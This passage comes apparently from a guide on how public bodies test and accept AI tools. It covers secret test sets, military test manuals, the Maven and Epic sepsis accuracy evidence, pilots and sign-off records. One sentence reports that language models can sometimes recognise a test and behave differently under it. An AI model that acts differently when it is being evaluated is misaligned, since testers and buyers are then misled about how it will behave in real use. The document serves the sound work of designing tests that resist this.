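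The safest way to keep test cases secret is to run the model where the data is held. NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme in July in which outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, but NIST aims to expand it to hundreds of tasks. A buyer still has to test its own configured tool, though it could ask the supplier to install it in the buyer's computing account. A supplier that only resells access to a closed model usually can't do this.

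Even a test set that is kept secret becomes less reliable with reuse, because every result the supplier receives reveals something about it. The limit on retests should also cover new versions of the tool. If a supplier submits 20 poor versions that each have a 5% chance of passing, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Sometimes the tested system isn't the one that users get. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. GSA's right to test systems "as deployed" addresses this problem for federal buyers. Other buyers can address it by testing through the same type of account, with the same settings and filters, that their staff will use.

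A system can also perform worse when people use it than when it is tested alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in less than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Many users left out important details, or got a correct suggestion and did not act on it. A supplier could report the 95% figure accurately and still badly mislead a buyer about how well the models work for users.

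Language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and may behave differently when tested. Invented names and exam-like questions are obvious clues. Mixing test letters with real post, which also helps to hide the test from the supplier, leaves fewer clues, but some may remain.

### How the US military does it

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets the procedure for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the letter tool might. The procedure centres on dividing the data into four kinds.

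| Dataset | Purpose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Check how well the model is learning and tune its settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measure what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Measure performance in operation | Testers only |

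The shared test set lets the developer and the testers check that they are measuring the same thing. If the developer reports a recall of 97% and the testers get 91% on the same cases, they have probably set up the system differently and can resolve the difference before the real test.

The independent set must have no cases in common with the other three. Testers must make it representative of operations and include some erroneous inputs. They also add new kinds of example to test how the system handles change. The set should grow over time. The programme manager and the testers together appoint a "trusted agent", who helps to maintain the test data. For the letter tool, an independent set might combine ordinary post from the last few months with upside-down scans, letters about a benefit that starts next year and letters in Welsh.

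Testers also have to define when a test is adequate, and the manual suggests two kinds of measure. One compares the test data with the training data, since a test made of near-copies of the training cases proves little. The other compares the test data with the operating environment, and in particular checks whether combinations of features are present. This second comparison is easy to neglect. If 30% of the agency's urgent letters are handwritten and 10% come from people writing in a second language, a random sample of 313 will contain about nine that are both, assuming the two are unrelated. Nine letters are enough to reveal a very high error rate but little else. The manual leaves the sample size and the pass mark to each programme, so testers still need the calculations in the previous section.

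The department wants testers to evaluate the operator together with the system. They must assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside its normal range, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. They also evaluate the users' instructions. In the agency's case, testers could disable the tool's flagging at 11 a.m. and record how long the clerks take to report it. If nobody notices until the next day, the agency needs an automatic alarm, however good the tool's recall is.

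Testers need access to do all this, and the manual tells them to work with the programme manager on getting it into the contract. The list covers:

- the developer's computing environment and its system for tracking versions
- the training and validation data
- the models, including their trained parameters, and the training methods
- documents that support claims about safety, security and performance
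- software emulations of the system and documentation of its interfaces

The stated standard is to provide enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results. Few civilian buyers could get this much detail, and many would not know how to use the parameters. But they could copy the practice of having testers help write the contract.

The manual's biggest gap is that it excludes generative AI, such as language models that write text, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these have matured. The exclusion still appears to be in place. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no revision of the manual in its entries up to April 2026. In July, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing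 (DOT&E), still presented the 2024 policy. DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to re-examine and overhaul the department's testing policies and manuals.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been adopting the systems that the manual leaves out. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January 2026 strategy that calls for the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also set up a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. In May, the number of frontier AI suppliers on the department's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now buys. They also argue that rushed evaluation can be self-defeating, because troops learn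 not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it.

### What the 2025 guidebooks add

Two advisory guidebooks cover developmental testing, which comes before an operational test. Guidance of this kind is generally not binding, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) recommends separate tests for average and worst-case performance. Conventional test designs measure a system at chosen points and assume that it behaves smoothly in between. An engineer who tests a radio at 0°C and 40°C can reasonably guess how it will work at 20°C. A learned system may handle a clean scan and a very blurred one but fail on a slightly blurred one, and no theory predicts where such failures lie.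 The guidebook warns that conventional designs tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

Finding the worst case therefore requires a search, in which the tester tries an input and uses the system's response to choose the next one. For the letter tool, a tester might start with an eviction letter that the tool flags, soften one phrase at a time, and keep whichever change lowers the urgency score most. If the tool stops flagging the letter while any clerk could still see that it is about an eviction, the tester has found a real weakness. But the search doesn't measure how common such letters are, because the tester went looking for them, so the agency still needs a random sample to estimate the tool's miss rate.

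The February guidebook describes generative AI more fully than the manual does, but says testing it is "still in its infancy". One reason is that people use these models for tasks nobody trained them to do. A tester has to establish both how well a model does the specified job and which other jobs users can trust it with. A buyer can make testing easier by limiting what the tool may do. For example, an assistant that only drafts replies about appeals is much easier to test than one that answers any question.

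The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers military systems that act physically in the world, such as uncrewed vehicles, but not business software or aids to human decisions. It explains that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety moves from the user towards the designers, developers and testers. It recommends adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the system while it operates and can step in. Under its approach, testing continues after acceptance. Its idea of certifying a system task by task would suit civilian buyers well. The agency could certify its tool for typed letters in English in May and add handwritten ones when the evidence supports it.

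### A fielded example: Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to detect objects in drone video and has since become a command system that helps select targets. It is one of the few military AI systems with public accuracy figures. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, its first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after trials began in the Middle East.

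Maven's accuracy has depended heavily on the setting. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also had trouble recognizing Russian tanks with their turrets blown off.

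These numbers are much weaker evidence than an operational test report would be. None of the accounts gives the number of images or separates missed tanks from false alarms, and image recognition has improved greatly since then. The comparison with soldiers also leaves out the most important case, a soldier working with Maven. The pair might beat the soldier's 84%, because the software never gets tired, or fall below it if the soldier trusts the software too much. The manual requires testers to evaluate people and machine together to find out which happens.

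All US combatant commands now use Maven for intelligence and operations, and the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The department is also extending it to logistics and budgeting. A system that spreads like this is repeatedly used in conditions where nobody has tested it. Maven is only one of the department's many AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports the department's own count of 378 uses of AI.

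### The sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so hospitals want early warning of it. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of much of the American population, offers a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but hospitals had little independent evidence of how well the model worked.

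Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on patient records from Michigan Medicine, a university hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers used clinical criteria to determine which patients had developed sepsis, then compared the results with the scores the model had calculated every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, its recall was 33% and its precision 12%. It would have raised an alert for 18% of all patients while missing 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in good time.

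Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. This is a fair complaint about the recall and precision figures, which depend on the threshold, but not about the AUC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients, whatever the threshold. A hospital could exchange misses for false alarms by moving the threshold, but improving the ranking would require retraining the model.

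Part of the problem was when the predictions were made. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and a model can use the record of those orders in its predictions. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. When they counted predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A test on complete records would have given it a higher score for this, even though a warning is of little use to a doctor who has already acted.

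Results elsewhere have varied. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied nine hospitals in one network and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses. In two Texas emergency departments, Daniel Ostermayer and colleagues (2024) measured a recall of about 15% and a precision of about 8%.

Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in an emergency department in Cleveland. For about half of them, the Epic model's alerts went to doctors and pharmacists. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial was small and limited to one hospital, but it measured outcomes that matter to patients, which the Michigan study did not. A mediocre model may still help if its alerts reach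 someone who can act on them quickly, in a department where sepsis is a constant worry. On a ward where one patient in five sets off an alert, staff may well stop checking the alerts.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use, so the Michigan figures do not apply to the current product. They are still a good reason not to accept a system just because hundreds of other organisations have.

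### Local validation, shadow running and pilots

A buyer can approach live use in three stages, each more realistic than the one before and more dangerous if the system is bad.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation on the buyer's past cases | Error rates on the buyer's own kind of case, and weak groups | Faults in the live connection, recent changes, how users react |
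| Shadow running on live cases, with outputs hidden from staff | Missing or late inputs, breakdowns, recent changes in the cases | How users react, and whether anyone is better off |
| Limited pilot, in which some staff act on the outputs | Ignored alerts, over-reliance, extra work, workarounds | Rare harms, slow changes in habits, results in very different offices |

In **local validation**, the buyer tests the system on its own past records, as Wong and colleagues did, but should do so before putting it into use. The agency runs the tool on several hundred of its own old letters that a panel has labelled. The main risk is that old files contain information that was not available when the decision had to be made, such as a clerk's stamp or a later phone note, and the test has to remove it. In hospital records, a blood result may carry the time when a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory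 reported it two hours later. A model tested on such records gets the result earlier than it would in use.

This stage should end when the tool has processed the agreed sample. For the letter tool, that sample is 313 urgent letters, of which it may miss no more than two. If the tool fails, the agency should send it back rather than move on in the hope that it will perform better in live use.

**Shadow running** finds problems that tests on old data miss. Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022) describe a model for spotting blocked kidneys in infants from ultrasound images at a Toronto children's hospital. Its AUC was 0.90 in development, but when the team ran it silently on new patients, without letting it affect their treatment, the AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had also changed. After the team corrected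 for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

The silent stage is also the best time to measure accuracy on live cases, because users have not yet changed the outcome. Once doctors act on a sepsis alert, prompt antibiotics may stop the patient from developing sepsis, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm.

Shadow running takes less work than it appears to if people are still doing the task by hand. In 20 working days, the agency receives about 8,000 letters, 400 of them urgent, and the clerks sort them all as usual. Suppose the tool misses 2% of urgent letters and flags 10% of routine ones, while the clerks miss 4% and raise no false alarms. The tool and the clerks will then disagree on roughly 780 letters, so the expert panel can concentrate on those and skip most of the others.

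The shadow run is weak at finding urgent letters that both overlook. About 6,840 letters would be flagged by neither. If the panel reads 300 of those at random and finds nothing urgent, there could still be more than 60 urgent ones among the rest, but a 2% limit allows only eight misses in total. To rule out even eight, the panel would have to read more than 2,000. The agency should therefore rely on the fully labelled sample for the miss rate, and use the shadow run mainly to check that the live service behaves as the tested one did.

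The shadow run can sensibly end after 20 consecutive working days, including a month-end, in which every letter reaches the tool and ends up in a queue, and the flag rate and known misses stay within the agreed limits. If the supplier changes anything, the count starts again. If the tool has not met this standard within, say, three months, the delivery fails. Without a deadline, a shadow run can continue for a year because nobody wants to make the decision.

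**A limited pilot** is the first stage that can harm people, and the only one that shows what staff do with the system. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) followed Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which had been very accurate in the laboratory, in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses often had to take photographs in poor light, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections added long waits. An accuracy test would not have found these problems, because none of them were errors in the model's diagnoses.

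Suppose the agency runs its pilot on a quarter of its post, about 100 letters a day. Five of these are urgent, or about 300 in 12 weeks. To keep people safe, a second group of clerks reads every unflagged letter the same day, which takes about an hour and a half. They also check the flagged letters that their colleagues dismissed, without knowing which these are. The agency then learns of every miss within hours and can stop the pilot as soon as the sequential test described earlier would reject the tool.

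The agency can end the pilot after 300 urgent letters and extend the tool to all offices if the tool and clerks together have missed no more than six. It would then be 95% confident that their joint miss rate is below the clerks' present 4%. Even if their true miss rate were 2%, they would meet this limit only about 60% of the time. An agency that finds this too strict should plan a longer pilot from the start.

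A pilot of this size can't show a modest improvement over the old way of working. Say clerks with the tool miss 2% of urgent letters and clerks without it miss 4%. If the agency divided letters between them at random, it would need about 1,140 urgent letters in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. The two groups together would take nearly half the urgent letters it receives in a year. Staff are also alert in a pilot because the tool is new and someone is watching, and a year later they may have stopped checking its work.

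### Is independent testing worth the wait?

Independent testing takes time and money, and the delay hurts people who need a working system. GAO found in June 2025 that the Pentagon's major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about ten in 2019. Programmes often attribute their delays to problems found in testing.

GAO considers testing to be mostly blamed for problems it didn't cause. In its account, programmes start with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the tests will go, and testing then exposes existing deficiencies. Operational testing also adds little direct cost, generally less than 1% of a programme's acquisition cost according to Michael Gilmore, who ran DOT&E from 2009 to 2017. GAO accepts that traditional testing comes too late to speed anything up. It recommends involving testers when a programme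 is first planned and testing in repeated small rounds, with regular feedback from users.

These tests find many problems. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective, four partly effective and three not effective. Over the previous nine years, it found 89 of 167 effective. Only three of 13 systems were suitable for use in the field, a judgement that covers reliability, safety and training. These were military systems of all kinds, many of them large and complicated, so the failure rate for a letter tool may be very different. But any office would recognise the common faults, most of which a test of the model alone would miss: immature software, unreliable networks, weak security, poor design for users and inadequate manuals.

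Independent tests have faults too, and they help a buyer little if the tester has the wrong version of the system or too few cases. DOT&E rated 16 of 26 test efforts that year as adequate, six as partly adequate and four as inadequate. One recurring reason for the lower ratings was that the tested system did not represent the one the forces were getting, as with the leaderboard version of Llama. In ten of its 28 reports, early testing had not produced enough data for a full assessment.

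Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to be bad and how soon anyone would notice. Suppose realistic testing delays the letter tool by three months. In that time, a good tool with a 2% miss rate would have missed 25 fewer urgent letters than the clerks, while a bad one with a 10% miss rate would have missed 75 more. If the agency would notice a bad tool after three months of use, waiting reduces the expected number of missed letters only when the chance of a bad tool is above 25%. If noticing would take a year, the bad tool would miss 300 more letters than the clerks, and the threshold falls to about 8%. Good monitoring therefore reduces the need for testing beforehand, but only for harms that somebody can still put right.

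Buyers without their own testers can share the testing, as hospitals with the same records software could have done before 2021. In August 2026, NIST published a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The framework sets out a four-stage method for assembling tests around an organisation's objectives.

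Even within the Pentagon's 30 days, the agency could label its old letters in the first two weeks and do a 20-day shadow run over the same month. It would not have time for the pilot, so its first evidence of how clerks use the tool would come from letters that nobody else was reading.

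## Who signs, and what if the evidence falls short?

When testing ends, the buyer has two decisions, which different people should make. The contracting officer, who manages the contract, decides whether the delivery meets its terms. The risk owner, a manager who will answer for what the system does in use, decides whether staff may rely on it.

### Two decisions, two signatures

In US federal purchasing, only a contracting officer or someone with delegated authority can accept a delivery. A manager who tells the supplier that the tool "looks fine" does not bind the government. But contracting officers rarely know what happens in a benefits office when an eviction letter goes astray. The head of claimant services knows this and controls the staff who would have to correct the error.

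The agency can accept the letter tool and still refuse to use it. If the tool meets its 2% limit but clerks wrongly dismiss too many of its flags, the agency must still pay for it. The head of claimant services should keep the tool switched off until the clerks handle flags better. Paying for an idle tool is expensive, so the agency has good reason to run the pilot before the contracting officer has to decide.

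Authorisation can also come before acceptance, as in the 12-week pilot described earlier. The risk owner lets staff act on some of the tool's flags while the agency can still reject the delivery.

If a form has only one signature box, people can seem to have agreed to more than they intended. A contracting officer who checked only the delivery may appear to have judged the tool safe, and a manager who only wanted to start using the tool may appear to have given up the right to reject it. Federal agencies may need a third signature, because a separate official authorises each system's security.

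The risk owner needs the power to switch the system off. The project manager is a poor choice to sign, because their reputation usually depends on the launch date. Testers shouldn't sign either, but they should write the results in the record themselves, and the signatories should not be able to edit those results.

### What the record should hold

Suppose the acceptance test includes 313 urgent letters, 94 handwritten and 219 typed, and the tool may miss at most two. It misses nine, all handwritten. The agency and the supplier agree to go ahead with typed letters only. The record might read as follows.

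| Entry | Letter tool |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Exact model version, prompts, flagging threshold and scanner settings, as logged during the test |
| Permitted use | Deciding the order in which clerks read typed letters; no decisions on claims |
| Results against each criterion | Urgent letters missed (limit 2%): typed 0 of 219, pass; handwritten 9 of 94, fail. False alarms (limit 10%): 8%, pass |
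| Open defects | Ignores the back of double-sided pages; the post room scans each side separately until the supplier fixes this |
| Remaining risk | Up to about 50 missed typed letters a year; clerks reach unflagged letters within five working days |
| Conditions | Handwritten letters go straight to clerks; a specialist reads 300 unflagged letters a month |
| Expiry date | 30 November, or any earlier change of version |
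| Signatories | Contracting officer, for acceptance of the typed-letter service; head of claimant services, for authorisation to use it |

The figure of 50 comes from the test. The tool missed none of the 219 letters, so the agency can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1.4% of typed urgent letters. The agency receives about 3,500 of those a year, and 1.4% of that is about 50. A manager can weigh 50 letters against the tool's benefits much more easily than a risk rating of "medium".

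The expiry date matters because temporary permissions without one tend to last until somebody complains. When the date passes, the tool should stop by default and the clerks should take over, so anyone who wants to keep it has to make the case again. The record should also have room for dissent. If the lead tester thinks the agency should wait, the head of claimant services should read that objection before signing, and anyone who investigates a missed letter a year later should read it too.

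### M-25-21 and high-impact AI

US agencies outside national security follow OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, which governs the use of AI. A separate memorandum, M-25-22, governs its purchase. M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept the idea of minimum safeguards for the riskiest uses. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both documents to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

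The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists some health uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosis and the allocation of care under public insurance. The letter tool is a borderline case because it doesn't decide anyone's claim, but it can determine whether a suicidal person gets a reply this week or next month. Each agency's Chief AI Officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact and documenting those decisions. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards would presumably start by classifying its use as not high-impact, so the reasons for that classification deserve as much scrutiny as a test result.

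Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency has to test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If the agency has no access to the code or model, it must test the system another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs. It also has to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on people, the costs, and when it will reassess.

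Next, a reviewer who took no part in developing the system examines the case. An official then signs to accept the remaining risk. The review comes first because it could do little to change the decision after the signature. The reviewer may, however, work for the same agency as the project team and may have the same boss.

OMB wants agency heads to delegate risk acceptance to "appropriate officials throughout the agency" so that they can act quickly. Delegation moves the decision closer to people who understand the work, but it can mean that a fairly junior official has to refuse a tool the head of the agency has already announced.

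The Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must publish their waivers, track them centrally and report them to OMB, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a note by the law firm Wiley. After a flood, for example, a benefits agency with 40,000 unread letters might reasonably use a waiver to postpone the full impact assessment for a month. The waiver would not change the contract, so the contracting officer could still reject the tool if it failed its acceptance test.

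If a high-impact system performs badly, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies again. If the agency cannot reduce the risk properly, it must stop using the system altogether.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the safeguards in place. Outsiders can check only part of what they did. Waivers are public, but agencies report on the other safeguards to OMB, through periodic reviews, annual inventories or on request. An inventory entry can record an agency's claim that it tested a system, but nobody else can judge the quality of the test without the number of cases and errors.

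Some evidence suggests that agencies are slow to learn from one another's purchases. In a 2026 review of 13 federal AI acquisitions, GAO found that four agencies, including the departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, had no policy requiring staff to collect lessons from their AI purchases. GAO thinks they are missing chances to reuse good contract terms, such as those on testing. The review does not measure compliance with M-25-21, but an agency that keeps no lessons from its last test will probably design the next one from scratch.

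### Clinical safety sign-off in England

England's health service divides safety work between the firm that makes the software and the organisation that uses it. The maker follows DCB0129, which requires a safety case. A hospital that deploys the software follows a companion standard, DCB0160, and must make its own safety case.

The hospital appoints a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician who knows how to manage risk. The safety team keeps a hazard log that lists each way the software could harm patients and rates the severity and likelihood of that harm. It then adds controls, such as training or a second check, and rates the hazard again. Guidance for the standard offers a five-by-five grid that converts the two ratings into a risk level from 1 to 5. Levels 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and level 3 is tolerable only if further reduction is impractical. The safety officer approves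 the final report, and senior management authorises deployment and accepts the remaining risk for the organisation.

The maker's safety case cannot replace the hospital's. The maker of a sepsis model can estimate how often its alerts are wrong, but it doesn't know that a certain ward has one nurse on duty at night.

M-25-21 requires only that the reviewer be uninvolved in developing the system. The English standard requires professional expertise, and a clinician who signs carelessly may have to answer to a professional regulator. But the safety officer often helps to plan the deployment and so may be less detached than OMB's reviewer. An ideal process would include both kinds of reviewer, though a small hospital might struggle to find even one qualified person. Neither regime sets a numerical pass mark, and two sensible clinicians can place the same hazard in different squares of the grid.

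Canada's federal government makes more of the process public. Its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. Each department completes an impact assessment, and the requirements grow with the level of impact. For systems above the lowest level, outside experts review the design, and the department publishes at least a plain-language summary of the review before launch. Reviewers who expect the public to read their findings may be more likely to resist pressure to rush, but they may also be more cautious about what they put in writing.

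### How people decide in practice

Ferreira and colleagues studied an acceptance decision unusually closely in the Brazilian project that built a model to sort citizens' proposals. For the study, published in November 2026, they examined 43 project records, including code changes, slides and meeting notes. They then interviewed six people for about an hour each, showed them reconstructed episodes from the project and asked for corrections.

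They found no numerical threshold that everyone shared. The data scientists looked at scores such as F1, which combines precision and recall, but an engineer said that stakeholders couldn't tell from the F1 what the result meant. Subject experts read examples and asked whether each proposal belonged under its theme. They judged one sample "still very far off", so the team knew to keep working but not when to stop. There was also a political judgment about whether the model was mature enough to launch without harming the platform's credibility.

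The project's documents recorded hardly any of this. Of the 61 criteria for acceptance, evaluation or success that the researchers extracted from them, one recorded an expert's judgment and none recorded an institutional condition. The rest were mostly technical scores and checks that the software worked. The electoral calendar blocked the launch of one version that the team considered ready, although nobody had measured whether it was. The researchers found no sign that anyone had checked whether the classifications helped the people they were for.

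The study has serious limits. The first author belonged to the project's AI team, conducted the interviews and did most of the analysis, although a second researcher reviewed the coding. Interviewees may have been less critical of their colleagues because one of those colleagues was interviewing them. The researchers did not interview citizens or ministry managers. The study also covers only one case, and it did not involve a purchase because a publicly funded team built the model.

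The proposed remedy takes little work and would suit a buyer too. Early in the project, the team and the subject experts agree on a sample to review, a threshold for passing, and a plan for evaluating the system in use. In the Brazilian case, experts might have read 200 classified proposals and accepted the model if it had put at least 170 under a sensible theme. People could then have argued openly about whether 170 was the right number.

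In city governments, often nobody notices that there is a decision to make. Nari Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees of seven US cities and found that cities often acquire AI outside the normal purchasing process, such as through free trials, purchases too small to need competing bids, or new features in software they already have. There is then no delivery to inspect and no date on which anyone has to sign. Interviews in seven cities cannot show how common this is, but these routes exist almost everywhere.

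The *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) from the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local American governments, includes a checklist that purchasing staff can use without technical knowledge. Staff check whether a product makes predictions or recommendations, whether it augments or replaces human decisions, and whether the company's marketing uses words like "personalized" or "adaptive". If any answer is yes, the product may be AI, and staff then judge its risk. Only medium and high-risk systems need a full review. The checklist will flag many harmless products, which seems acceptable because it also flags the risky ones. A city would also need to apply it to free tools and updates, which a purchasing officer may never see.

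### The Pentagon's shrinking testing office

Independent testers are better placed than a project team to report bad news, provided there are enough of them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In his memorandum, Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

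GAO reported on the effects in June 2026. Its breakdown by team adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. Warren's letter cites a higher starting figure of 126, also from GAO. The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to four and had five by January.

The office also reduced the number of weapons programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons. Even so, based on GAO's breakdown, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly four. This is a rough measure of workload because it leaves out military staff and the contractors who used to help.

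Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stopped contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. Its evidence about risk comes largely from the staff who were left with the extra work, and it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a shortfall. But such a case would be hard to find, because undocumented shortfalls do not appear in audits.

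As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's faster purchasing route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Staff worry that the armed services could choose the route to avoid some tests.

By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says readers now need a Defense Department access card to read them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. POGO, a watchdog group, quotes the department as calling the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security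 posture".

The worry is reasonable, because AI models are good at combining scattered facts. But removing old reports does little to address it, because they had been public for years and anyone interested could have kept copies. On 17 August, POGO found that the department had removed only the links and the files were still accessible on its site. POGO has also posted copies. Warren and her co-signatories point out that the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report. For future reports, the Pentagon could delay publication or leave out details of unrepaired faults. As things stand, outsiders lose one of the few regular accounts of what independent testers find in delivered systems.

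The Pentagon's AI oversight has a similar shortage of people. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who used to report directly to the deputy secretary but, GAO notes, has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025. The central office writes guidance that the armed services and defence agencies have to apply.

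GAO asked ten of these bodies about one AI system each in the summer of 2025. Four had not identified the system's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor its outputs continuously after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). But nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. A council meant to resolve shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, but they suggest that some officials would struggle to fill in the "remaining risk" line of a sign-off record.

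The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. Officials had told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during its restructuring.

### Signing under pressure

Refusing a system causes immediate problems. A minister may have promised it, the project team is left with nothing to do, and the funding may lapse at the end of the financial year. Accepting a bad system causes harm later, mostly to people who had no part in the decision.

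Before the results arrive, the buyer can write down what will happen after a pass, a narrow failure and a clear failure, and who may depart from that plan. Anyone who overrules the testers should have to sign the record and give a reason. The buyer should also keep the old process in place until it decides whether to accept the tool. If the benefits agency has already moved its letter-sorting clerks to other jobs, the head of claimant services can't really refuse the tool.

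Sometimes the best decision is to accept a system with restrictions, as in the typed-letter agreement. If the agency used the tool on all its post, it could expect to miss up to about 190 urgent letters a year, hardly fewer than the 200 its clerks miss now. Roughly 140 of those 190 would be handwritten. If clerks keep the handwritten letters and still miss 4% of them, the total falls to about 110. The agency would forgo that improvement if it waited for a perfect tool.

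However, the agency found the handwriting problem by looking through the failures, and anyone who looks long enough will find a pattern. Suppose the tool had missed only three letters, all handwritten. If handwriting made no difference, this would happen less than 3% of the time. But someone who checked ten unrelated features, each present in 30% of the letters, would have nearly a one in four chance of finding one that all three missed letters shared. With only three misses, the agency should therefore test the tool on at least 149 fresh typed urgent letters and accept it for typed post only if it misses none. In fact, the tool missed nine letters, all handwritten. Luck is not a plausible explanation for that, so the 219 typed letters are probably enough.

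A restriction must also work without anyone having to remember it. The scanning software can send handwritten letters to the clerks automatically, and the agency can test that it does. A warning label is much weaker. In 2024, journalists at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings about relying on its answers, but a business owner who has to check every answer with a lawyer gains little from using it.

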